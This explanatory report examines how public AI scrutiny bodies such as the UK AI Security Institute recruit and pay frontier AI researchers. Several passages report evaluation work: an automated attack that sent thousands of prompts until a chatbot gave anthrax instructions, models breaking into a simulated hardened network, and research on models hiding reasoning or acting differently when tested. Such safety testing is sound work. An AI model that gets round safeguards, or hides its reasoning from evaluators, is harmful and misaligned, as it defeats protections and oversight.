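# Recruiting and Retaining Frontier AI Researchers in Public Scrutiny Bodies

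## What scrutiny bodies do and where AI expertise sits

A public scrutiny body is a state-funded organisation that checks the claims, systems or advice of others and reports to government, parliament or the public. Audit offices do this for public spending. Garance Burke of the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), gives the example of cars. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes vehicles carrying dummies into walls, and its researchers analyse the data, publish it and set national standards. Since 2023 several governments have created bodies to do a similar job for artificial intelligence. Recruiting for these bodies is awkward because most people who understand the strongest AI systems work for the companies the bodies have to check. These companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable models and include OpenAI,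 Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It tests frontier models, often before developers release them, and says it has over 100 technical staff. It has no regulatory power, according to a 2026 New York Times report in The Indian Express, so it depends on developers' cooperation.

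Its US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department unit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under a plan NIST (2025) announced, and took its present name in autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the unit as industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. According to Associated Press figures, it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. On 8 November 2026, it had no permanent leader.

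The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, which set it up in 2024 to help enforce the EU's AI Act. Unlike the other two bodies, it has legal powers behind it. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself and fine the developer.

### Choosing, testing and judging

A verifier is anyone who has to judge whether people can rely on AI advice or on a claim about an AI system. For example, an official might ask a chatbot how exposed a hospital's network is to attack, or a company might assure a minister that its model will not help attackers. In both cases, the verifier has to choose a question worth asking, run a test, and decide whether the answer is reliable.

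UK AISI published a good example of this work on 1 December 2026. Its researchers built Zero Energy, a simulation of the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the US security company SpecterOps helped build it, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security architecture, and nobody deliberately added a vulnerability. The model starts on one machine with network access but no login, and has to obtain the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the research part of the network. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

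That set-up tests what a model can do alone against a hardened network that no human is defending. UK AISI did not measure how much the same models would help a human attacker, which may matter more to a minister worried about criminal gangs. Evaluators also have to guess how hard to make a test. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, but *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that a model solved it the first time the institute used it. People with priority access to the best models had underestimated the next ones, and a team without that access would presumably have done worse.

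Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, complains that earlier tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) checked only the final outcome, such as whether the agent had booked the flight, and so missed errors along the way. His complaint appears in Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a digest of the Associated Press reporting.

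Hands-on experience probably matters most when running the test. A model's score depends on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and memory, and on how much time and money the tester allows. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A tester who stopped every run at ten hours would have recorded at least half of them as failures and made both models seem much less dangerous.

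A tester can misjudge safeguards in the same way. In the New York Times report, four UK AISI experts asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually complied. An examiner who stopped after typing a few requests would have judged the safeguard effective.

Someone then has to interpret the result, and UK AISI's report on Zero Energy spends a lot of space on this. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team, its software patches dated from before September 2026, and the testers had turned off one Windows defence because it clashed with their virtual machines. They also found that they had misconfigured a router, which let the model fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without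 first breaking into the outer machines.

All of that made the task easier than an attack on a comparable real company. But the institute also calls its findings a floor, since better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human operator could improve on them. Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the National Cyber Security Centre, called the result a significant step up but cautioned that it does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. A government needs people who know Windows security and people who know models to get from "solved in every run" to a judgement like his. Even the headline number has to be read carefully. The Jakarta Post gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, a third of the median, presumably because it describes a single run.

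Developers' own claims are harder to check, because a verifier often cannot repeat the work behind them. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which UK AISI's directors wrote on 30 November, discusses AI systems that do AI research. According to Inc. Russia's account of the letter, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so public bodies risk learning late what the models can do. Many of the letter's statistics also rest on developers' internal estimates. One is that Anthropic's model, Claude, did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision. Outsiders can only guess how far to trust such a number unless someone on their staff knows how a laboratory would have produced it.

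### Skill that papers do not carry

Much of what that person knows is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and cannot get from papers. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who named the idea, used the example of riding a bicycle. In frontier AI, tacit knowledge includes how to spread a training run across thousands of chips and keep it going through hardware failures, which engineers often have to fix by hand. It also includes a sense of how a model behaves when its instructions are badly written, and of whether a strange result comes from the model or a bug in the test.

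Published work could replace some of this, but developers publish less than they used to. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field, finds that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) or the size of the training data for several of their largest systems. The New York Times report says that UK AISI's researchers also receive no information about how developers train the top models. Someone who has trained a similar model can fill part of that gap from experience.

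Not every examiner needs to come from a frontier developer. SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre brought network security expertise to Zero Energy, and UK AISI draws its staff from intelligence agencies and universities as well as technology companies. A microbiologist who has never trained a model can judge whether a recipe for a pathogen would work. Experience with frontier models matters most for getting a model to show its full ability and for anticipating the next one. Mistakes in these tasks are also the hardest to notice from outside, because a weak test produces the same low score as a weak model.

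### Where the people and the machines are

Frontier technical talent, the researchers and engineers able to train, test or take apart the most capable models, has been moving into companies for about two decades. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented the shift in the journal *Science* in 2023. According to Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, they found that roughly 70% of people with a doctorate in AI were taking jobs in private industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. Companies built the largest models of the year 96% of the time and led on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, 91% of the time. Thompson also pointed out that one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build a different model and compare the two, which an auditor without money or computing power can't do.

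The AI Index attributes 87 of 2025's 95 notable models (91.6%) to industry, five to partnerships between companies and universities, and one to academia. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI uses its judgement to pick notable models for technical advance, historical significance or high citation counts, and it keeps adding to the list. Stanford HAI's online edition credits the United States with 59 notable models in 2025, while the printed chapter has 50. "Over 90%" is therefore a safer figure than 91.6%. The 96% in the 2023 study covered only the largest models, so comparing the two figures can't show a decline.

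The figures for new doctorates have moved the other way since 2022, toward academia. In the United States and Canada, 280 new AI PhDs went into industry in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number who took academic posts rose from 79 to 145, according to the education chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Among those who entered industry, academia or government, industry's share fell from 77% to 65%. The report also gives a figure of 62.75%, which is industry's share of all graduates, including those who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation. Government's share in 2024 was about 2%, or nine people by subtraction from the report's totals, up from two people in 2021.

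Nine new recruits is very few, but the figure understates how many people governments can hire, because experienced researchers also change jobs mid-career. One study, summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, linked publication records to US Census Bureau employment data to follow 42,000 AI researchers for two decades. By 2019, 68% of them worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. Those who left academia for good wrote 65% fewer papers a year afterwards and took out far more patents. A patent is public too, but it exists to protect an invention and rarely includes the know-how behind it, so each departure probably leaves outsiders with a little less to learn from.

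Computing power affects where AI expertise sits because people learn to train and test large models where the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the computing power they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates use in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Its median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under 1 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind's runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million. With 1 million H100-equivalents, a laboratory could do dozens of training runs on the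 scale of GPT-4 at once.

The five developers together have about 6.1 million. The AI Index estimates world capacity at 17.1 million, so if the two estimates are comparable, these developers use a little over a third. As Epoch AI points out, that leaves a lot of computing power outside the top laboratories. A government with a budget could rent some of it, but would find it harder to hire people who have spent years running experiments at the scale of those laboratories.

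### Four views on where a verifier's staff should come from

The pay gap is the difference in total yearly pay, including salary, allowances, bonus, shares and pension, between a public post and a comparable industry post. Shares matter a great deal in AI. Some UK AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to join. A secondment is a temporary posting in which a person works for one organisation while still employed by another. An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside a developer with access to its systems and staff.

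The revolving door is the movement of people, in either direction, between a scrutiny body and the industry it scrutinises. UK AISI promotes its hires from industry, telling applicants that its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two common rules try to limit the harm the revolving door can do. A cooling-off period bars people from certain jobs, or from lobbying former colleagues, for a set time after they leave public office. Recusal means staying out of decisions in which one has a personal or financial interest. Both rules are meant to prevent regulatory capture, in which a public body serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Capture can happen without bribery or bad faith, because examiners who share the industry's assumptions, or hope to work in it next, may stop asking unwelcome questions.

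People who agree that a public verifier needs this expertise hold four views on how it should get it. Some would attract researchers with public purpose, close work with unreleased models and colleagues worth learning from, and accept that salaries will trail industry's. Others think governments should pay close to market rates, because a body that relies on staff accepting low pay will recruit only those who can afford to, and will lose many of them later. A third group would borrow staff through secondments and outside evaluators, reasoning that the knowledge will stay with the developers and that governments do better to draw on it there. Those who put independence first worry that the expertise will come with conflicts of interest, and would accept a somewhat less expert examiner who has no stake in the result.

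## The case for hiring on mission and access

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the UK government's new AI taskforce in June 2023. Four months later he reported that his hardest problem so far had been persuading leading AI researchers to join the government, because their pay in industry had risen sharply. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). UK AISI grew out of that taskforce and still uses the same argument to recruit.

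Pay is only one reason people join frontier developers. Hogarth also listed prestige and the chance to learn, and a public body can offer both if it has hard problems and good people. It can also offer a few things that no company can. It needs so few researchers that it doesn't have to appeal to the typical one. If one in twenty of the new American and Canadian AI PhDs who went into industry in 2024 had preferred public work at lower pay, that would have made 14 recruits, and UK AISI began that year with about 23 technical researchers. Lower pay might also help with selection, since it puts off people who would leave for a better offer.

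Some people behave as the argument predicts. Xander Davies, a computer scientist who leads the team that attacks AI safeguards, went to UK AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. According to the New York Times report in The Indian Express, colleagues of his turned down multimillion-dollar packages for jobs that, below senior leadership, pay at most £145,000. Newspaper profiles don't include the people who turned the institute down, so these examples show that the approach can work but not how often it does.

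### What a public body can offer

Early access to models is probably the best thing these bodies can offer. Researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic can work with their own company's unreleased models but don't normally get to take apart a rival's. UK AISI's recruits can study models from different companies, and its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, lists "pre-release access to multiple frontier models" among the benefits. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model named Mythos from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States that could test it, and published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Security researchers outside Anthropic must have had few other ways to study it.

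But the institute can't guarantee this benefit, because developers grant access voluntarily. In September 2026 it disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to a later version, Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the following month that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A candidate considering job offers in September would have had reason to question the value of the institute's access.

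Researchers also want computing power. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) set a goal of giving researchers in government the same resources for safety work that they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. It borrowed computing power from the data science team at 10 Downing Street, the prime minister's office, and helped the University of Bristol launch Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with thousands of specialised chips. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned the taskforce into an institute, it gave the institute priority access to the national computing resource that includes Isambard-AI.

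Thousands of chips is a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer uses, but testing a finished model takes much less computing than training one. Researchers who want to find out how existing models fail can therefore get a lot done at a public body, though those who want to build the next frontier model have little reason to join one.

UK AISI promises opportunities to publish and the freedom to pursue research "without product pressure". This appeals more now than it did in 2023, because developers disclose less about their own work. However, the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, so researchers may be unable to publish their most interesting results. Still, DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments can properly test for national security dangers, because such tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. Somebody who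 wants to know whether a model would help to build a weapon may therefore have to work for the state.

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute, says that companies can't mark their own homework and that checking them "is the job of democratic institutions". A researcher who agrees will find few jobs doing this in industry. The work can also give researchers direct access to people in power. Jade Leung, who had led work on AI governance at OpenAI, joined the taskforce in October 2023 and later became UK AISI's chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), she reported directly to him and split her time between Downing Street and the institute. A safety researcher in a large company would usually have several managers between them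 and the chief executive, and might have to argue against a product launch.

Good colleagues attract more good colleagues. Hogarth recalls that in July 2023, when he was making the first hires, a potential recruit told him that he might get some good people but would probably never get someone like Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By February 2024, Irving had agreed to join as a research director. Hogarth (2024) announced this in *AI Safety Institute* and immediately used the news to recruit, inviting readers who would love to work with Irving, Leung and the other directors to apply. Irving later said he found it "extremely motivating to do technical work in this interdisciplinary context".

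Departures can also reverse that effect. The careers page still carries Irving's endorsement, but it now describes him as the former chief scientist and lists the Oxford professor Yarin Gal as a former research director. A body that recruits through its current staff has to replace those who leave with people of the same standing.

### From one researcher to about a hundred

Sunak traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He recalls them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. The government announced the taskforce in April 2023 and gave it an initial £100 million.

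DSIT employed about 1,500 civil servants, and when Hogarth arrived in June only one of them was a frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD in April to join the department after Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, recruited him. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined.

The taskforce called itself "a start-up inside government" and hired from both government and the AI field. Ollie Ilott, its director, came from the prime minister's private office and had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford, and David Krueger came from Cambridge to help plan the research. Other early recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, and the AI safety organisations Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Leung joined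 in October, as did Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI who had led an ethics team at Twitter.

In November 2023, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. Nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release, which the new institute could use to attract recruits. Irving and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, joined as research directors early the next year. In May, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced that over 30 technical researchers had started work and that the institute planned to open an office in San Francisco to recruit on both sides of the Atlantic.

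Hogarth's progress reports, and the New York Times for 2026, give these figures for the institute's growth:

| Date | Staff | Combined years of frontier AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 frontier researcher | 3 |
| September 2023 | – | over 50 |
| October 2023 | – | 150 |
| Early 2024 | 23 technical researchers | 168 |
| May 2024 | over 30 technical researchers | – |
| May 2026 | roughly 100 employees of all kinds | – |

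The taskforce measured its own success by its researchers' combined experience, which is a generous measure. A ten-year veteran adds ten years to the total even if they also keep a university chair, and the total doesn't show how long anyone stays. The 168 years average about seven for each of the 23 researchers, if the two figures cover the same people. That is a senior team for such a young field, so the mission had attracted more than new graduates.

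The headcounts make recruiting look harder. In February 2024 Hogarth wanted 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year. The institute added about two a month until May, and would have needed closer to three a month to reach even the bottom of that range. It eventually got well past the range, claiming over 100 technical staff by late 2026. That figure seems inconsistent with the newspaper's count of roughly 100 employees in all, but the institute may have kept growing after May, or it may count people on loan and part-time researchers.

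Money was less of a constraint than it is for most new public bodies. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. For a researcher leaving a secure job, such a promise probably matters nearly as much as the salary. The New York Times puts the government's total backing at £360 million. The Associated Press comparison with the US body implies about £60 million a year at the same exchange rate, which would make £360 million about six years' funding. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government announced another £120 million for the institute in October 2026.

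The institute has worked under three prime ministers, which suggests it was more than Sunak's personal project. But a government can change a mission more easily than a contract. When ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name, someone who had joined to work on a wider set of harms might reasonably have wondered what else would change. The leadership has changed as well. Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May 2026, and by the end of November de Zoete and Burnikell were signing letters as directors. Leung gave up her full-time roles at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

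### Hiring without open competition

Quick hiring is the hardest part of the offer for the civil service to deliver. UK law normally requires departments to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition, and the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces this through its Recruitment Principles. Open competition exists to stop ministers and officials giving jobs to their friends, but it takes time. AI specialists, by contrast, normally go from application to starting work in one week, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

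Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows the Commission to except an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if it enables a department to take part in a government employment initiative. The second ground has little to do with AI research. In 2024 UK AISI and its parent department went to the Commission, arguing that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent strategic goal and that the roles needed AI skills they couldn't find elsewhere in government.

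The Commission tried out class approvals, which give permission for a defined type of post, because considering each researcher separately would have used up much of the time saved. UK AISI could hire a small number of people for these posts without full open competition if it followed an agreed recruitment process, which included technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported regularly on how it was using the permission, and the Commission checked that it was meeting the conditions.

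Once the Commission was satisfied, it expanded the pilot and raised DSIT's exception allowance, which is apparently a limit on how many appointments the department can make this way. (This is separate from the technical talent allowance, which is part of a researcher's pay.) The Commission calls the arrangement "earned autonomy" and has since extended it to other organisations.

Supporters of the mission view think hiring speed matters as much as anything on the careers page. A candidate who has two offers and hears nothing from the government for three months will take one of them, however much they care about the public interest. Leung says the process allowed the institute to "compete successfully for highly technical, globally sought-after talent". Neither she nor the Commission gives the institute's current hiring time, so it's hard to tell how close it is to one week.

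The obvious objection is that exceptions weaken open competition where it may matter most, in a new body with a lot of money and close links to a few companies. Much of the early recruitment ran through personal networks. A minister recruited Rajkumar, and Hogarth thanked AI researchers who had been telling their contacts to join. Recruiting this way finds good people quickly, but mostly people the current staff already know. An equally able researcher outside those networks may never hear about the job, and a technical interview with the chosen candidate can't show whether someone better would have applied.

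Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, replies that it helped the institute by applying the existing principles with judgement and flexibility, "not by lowering standards". The Commission also points to its monitoring and its publication of exceptions. UK AISI can add that it advertises jobs on a public website, so a class approval needn't mean hiring through private conversations.

This is a fair defence of the process, but the Commission publishes only the exceptions at Pay Band 2 and above, meaning directors and more senior officials. Most researchers hold posts well below that level, so their appointments probably don't appear on the public list. The Commission also doesn't say how many people UK AISI has hired through class approvals, or whether it ever refused a request. Since the Commission approved the scheme and then described it as a success, outsiders would find it easier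 to agree if it published a yearly total of these hires.

Exceptions also affect how long people stay. The Commission describes them as a way to get specialist skills "for a fixed period", so a researcher hired through one presumably has a fixed-term post. That suits people who see the job as a government "tour of duty", as some of the staff do. It also means the institute has to make the case for its mission to new people as each term ends.

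### Interviews, nationality and vetting

Applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short written statement. They then complete one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders. These three to six stages would be hard to fit into a week. The institute says it adapts the process to the role and the candidate, so a well-known researcher may have fewer stages.

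People applying for policy or operations jobs also send a CV and have two to four interviews, sometimes with a presentation or a take-home task. The institute doesn't make them answer in the STAR format (situation, task, action, result), which is common in large organisations and often baffles outsiders. Someone who has spent ten years writing code has probably never practised describing their achievements under four headings, and could lose to a weaker candidate who has.

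The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. For other posts it has to follow the normal civil service nationality rules, which admit Commonwealth citizens, people with indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status, and some others. A Canadian can therefore apply to be a policy analyst, while an American who has never lived in Britain can apply to be an engineer but usually not a policy analyst. The wider rule for technical staff is close to a necessity, given where frontier developers do most of their hiring.

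Security vetting limits some of that openness. In its *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 notice for technical researchers, the AI Security Institute encourages people of any nationality to apply. Successful candidates need to pass a criminal record check and meet a basic security standard that applies across government, neither of which should be a problem for most foreign researchers. But the institute also states a strong preference for people eligible for a Counter Terrorism Check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, as does the next level, Security Clearance. Developed Vetting, the highest of the three, usually requires ten years or more.

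A researcher who moves from San Francisco can therefore get a visa and a job, but would usually have to wait two years to qualify for the clearance the institute would like them to have already. Some roles need only basic vetting, so the wait delays people more often than it excludes them. But it would rule out nearly everyone who has built a career abroad from any post that needs Developed Vetting.

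The residence rules probably also affect which companies the institute recruits from. Google DeepMind is based in London, and many of its staff have lived in Britain long enough to qualify, whereas most researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic live in California. The planned San Francisco office might have helped, but in November 2026 the careers page mentioned only UK workplaces, in central London with the option of government offices in six other towns and cities.

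There is a good reason for these requirements. UK AISI works with the intelligence agencies on weapons and cyberattacks, and a foreign state that wanted to learn how to get past a model's safeguards would have few better options than placing someone on the team that breaks them. On the mission view, the rules still make recruiting harder, because the most sensitive work is part of what makes the job attractive and newly arrived foreign recruits are the least likely to be able to do it.

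### Who a mission attracts

Hiring on mission could leave a public body with staff who all think alike, because a mission appeals most to people who already believe in it. Three of the five places the taskforce named as sources of its early recruits were organisations devoted to AI safety. According to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, an early advert for a research engineer asked for people who "care deeply about the societal impacts and long-term implications of their work". Chowdhury, an expert in the harms AI already causes, had stepped back by February 2024, three months after the taskforce announced her, partly to concentrate on her other projects. Summerfield joined at about the same time to lead research on societal impacts, so work on the subject continued.

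If staff shared an outlook, they would still run their tests competently, but the outlook would skew which tests they chose and how worried they were by the results. People who joined because they fear engineered pandemics will look for dangerous biology, and may give less thought to a model that quietly gives bad advice to benefits officials. Ministers who don't share that fear may also discount the findings, even when they are correct.

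The institute can reply that its staff come from several professions, and that it looks for "pragmatists" who drop work that doesn't affect decisions. Its early results were also mixed. In May 2024 it reported that models struggled in some areas and could provide harmful knowledge in others. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic about catastrophic risk, welcomed the institute's creation, hoping it would bring "hard data" to a field full of speculation.

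Hiring from different professions doesn't guarantee a range of opinions, since a former spy and a neuroscientist can both have joined because they fear the same disaster. Openness is probably a better safeguard. In 2024 the institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, so a sceptical researcher can run similar tests and dispute the results. That works only for research the institute publishes and models outsiders can access.

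### Vacancies in late 2026

All of this depends on there being jobs to apply for. On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute's job board had eight listings. Four were vacancies: an engineering lead for research on human influence, a senior software engineer for chemical and biological risks, a leader for work on the risks of AI agents, and a researcher or engineer to test AI systems for misaligned behaviour. The other four, including one for a research director, were expressions of interest, which let the institute collect names in case a suitable post comes up.

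By 23 November the careers page had no open technical roles, though it still advertised for a workplace technology engineer to help run the institute's own systems. The institute may have filled the October posts or closed applications while it interviewed. It may also have been waiting for the extra £120 million in the government's 28 October Budget, or for its new directors to decide how to spend it. One day's listings aren't enough to tell which. But a researcher attracted by early access, good colleagues and a public purpose would have found no research post to apply for that day.

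## The case for paying close to market rates

People who favour market pay accept that some good researchers will work for the state for less, but doubt that a body can staff itself with such people for ten years. A lower salary is much easier to accept for a 25-year-old who shares a flat and has a lot to learn from senior colleagues than for a 35-year-old with children and a London mortgage. The pay gap also widens with experience, because industry pay rises faster than public pay. A body that pays a fraction of market rates should therefore expect to hire people early in their careers or between industry jobs, and to lose them at about the point when they could run a difficult test unsupervised.

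Short stays mean more hiring and less experienced staff, even when everyone leaves on good terms. In *Cyber Security researcher*, an old advert still online in September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked for recruits who could stay at least 24 months. If a body with 100 researchers kept each of them for exactly two years, it would have to hire 50 people a year to stay the same size, and its researchers would have been there for one year on average. If they stayed for four years, it would need 25 hires a year, and the average would rise to two years. Much of the skill in this work is tacit, so departing researchers take most of it with them, often to a developer.

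### What UK AISI pays

UK AISI pays technical staff a civil service base salary plus a technical talent allowance, which is part of their regular monthly pay. The allowance exists because civil service pay scales, including the separate framework for digital and data specialists, don't go high enough.

The total has five levels, from £65,000 to £145,000, and it hasn't changed in any advert from early 2025 to September 2026. A copy from April 2025 on the jobs site Jobijoba starts with the same lowest level, and the full set appears in AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist*, an advert from October 2025, and in AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, which closed on 30 September 2026. What changed is the split between base and allowance:

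| Level | Total pay | Base, October 2025 | Base, June 2026 | Base, September 2026 | Allowance, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £37,150 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £44,195 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £58,040 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £71,525 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
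| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £71,525 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

Base pay at the top two levels rose by 8.5% in under a year, but the institute cut the allowance by the same number of pounds. At Level 7 the allowance fell from £76,230 to £70,395, which kept total pay at £145,000. If the institute treats existing staff as it treats recruits, a Level 7 researcher got no rise. With inflation at 3% a year, £145,000 in September 2026 would buy about £6,000 less than it did in April 2025.

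The institute has hardly raised its pay ceiling since it opened. Its first adverts, in November 2023, offered £85,000 to £135,000, according to the technology news site The Stack. It has since added a lower-paid level and a higher one that raised the maximum by £10,000. Treasury guidance from 2018 required ministerial approval for new public salaries of £150,000 or more, which probably explains why the scale stops at £145,000.

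Few recruits start near the top of the pay scale. The AI Security Institute's advert *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed in June 2026, listed all five levels, but the institute expected to hire at Level 4, or at Level 5 for exceptional candidates. The job was to study whether models hide their reasoning or behave differently when they detect a test, and experience with models of 100 billion parameters or more counted in an applicant's favour. An applicant with that experience could realistically expect an offer of £85,000 to £95,000.

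The pension is valuable but smaller than it looks, because the institute contributes 28.97% of base salary and nothing on the allowance, so a Level 7 researcher gets the same pension as a Level 6 colleague. The institute's contribution at Level 7 was £19,923 in October 2025 and £21,613 in September 2026. The usual civil service scheme pays a retirement income instead of building up a pot of money, and each year's work adds 2.32% of that year's pensionable pay to the yearly pension. One year at Level 7 therefore adds about £1,730.

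Candidates can easily misjudge the employer's pension contribution. An April 2026 copy of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Security Researcher, AISI* lists a contribution of £24,624 on a salary of £85,000, which is 28.97% of the whole salary. The institute's own adverts apply that rate only to base salary, which here is £42,495 and would give a contribution of £12,311. Somebody probably entered the full salary in a standard government form.

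### What developers pay

Developers pay a salary plus shares that employees usually earn over several years. The two are best considered separately, because a government could match the salary but has no shares to offer.

The pay gap is smallest at the start of a career. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship for people moving into AI safety research. Its stipend for the 2026 groups in Britain is about £2,300 a week, equivalent to roughly £120,000 a year. A Level 3 researcher at UK AISI earns about 60% of that, but has a longer contract and a pension.

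In mid-career the difference is much larger. In 2025 Anthropic advertised American research engineer jobs at salaries of about $315,000 to $560,000 (£236,000 to £420,000 at $1.33 to the pound), not counting shares. A Level 5 salary of £105,000 to £115,000 is between a quarter and a half of that. Salaries are often lower in London than in San Francisco, so the gap would often be narrower for someone who intends to stay in Britain.

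For senior people, most of the money is in shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share awards for the year averaged about $1.5 million (£1.1 million) per employee. A researcher with that award and a salary at the top of Anthropic's range would get more than ten times the Level 7 salary. A few enormous awards raise the average, and shares in a private company are hard to sell and may fall in value. The gap is therefore smaller for a typical engineer, though candidates for UK AISI's most senior posts are unlikely to be typical.

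UK AISI's highest salary is only 2.2 times its lowest, while industry pay multiplies many times over a career. This difference is the best evidence in these figures for the staffing pattern that advocates of market pay predict. A new graduate might lose perhaps £50,000 a year by taking the public job, while a senior researcher might lose £1 million. The mission can still attract senior researchers, as it did Geoffrey Irving, but they have to give up far more than graduates do.

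### Pay rules in Washington and Brussels

Other governments have less freedom than the UK to match market pay. Most white-collar federal employees in the United States are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades and extra money for expensive cities. The law caps that pay at $197,200 in 2026, which is Level IV of the Executive Schedule, the scale for senior political appointees. NIST, which houses the US unit that tests AI models, has used its own broader pay bands since the late 1980s. These give managers more freedom to set a recruit's pay within a range, but the same cap applies.

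There are several exceptions. An agency can add a recruitment or retention incentive, normally up to 25% of salary for each year the person agrees to stay, although salary and incentives together normally can't exceed $253,100 in 2026. An agency can also ask the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, for "critical position" pay, which can raise the salary itself to as much as that figure. Congress limited critical position pay to 800 posts across the government. Even using every exception, an agency would offer less than the bottom of Anthropic's 2025 salary range.

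NIST's testing unit may be limited more by its budget than by the pay ceiling, though. If each employee cost $400,000 in pay and overheads, its budget of about $10 million a year would cover 25 people and leave nothing for computing. Without more money, an exemption from the ceiling would mostly let the unit hire fewer people at higher salaries.

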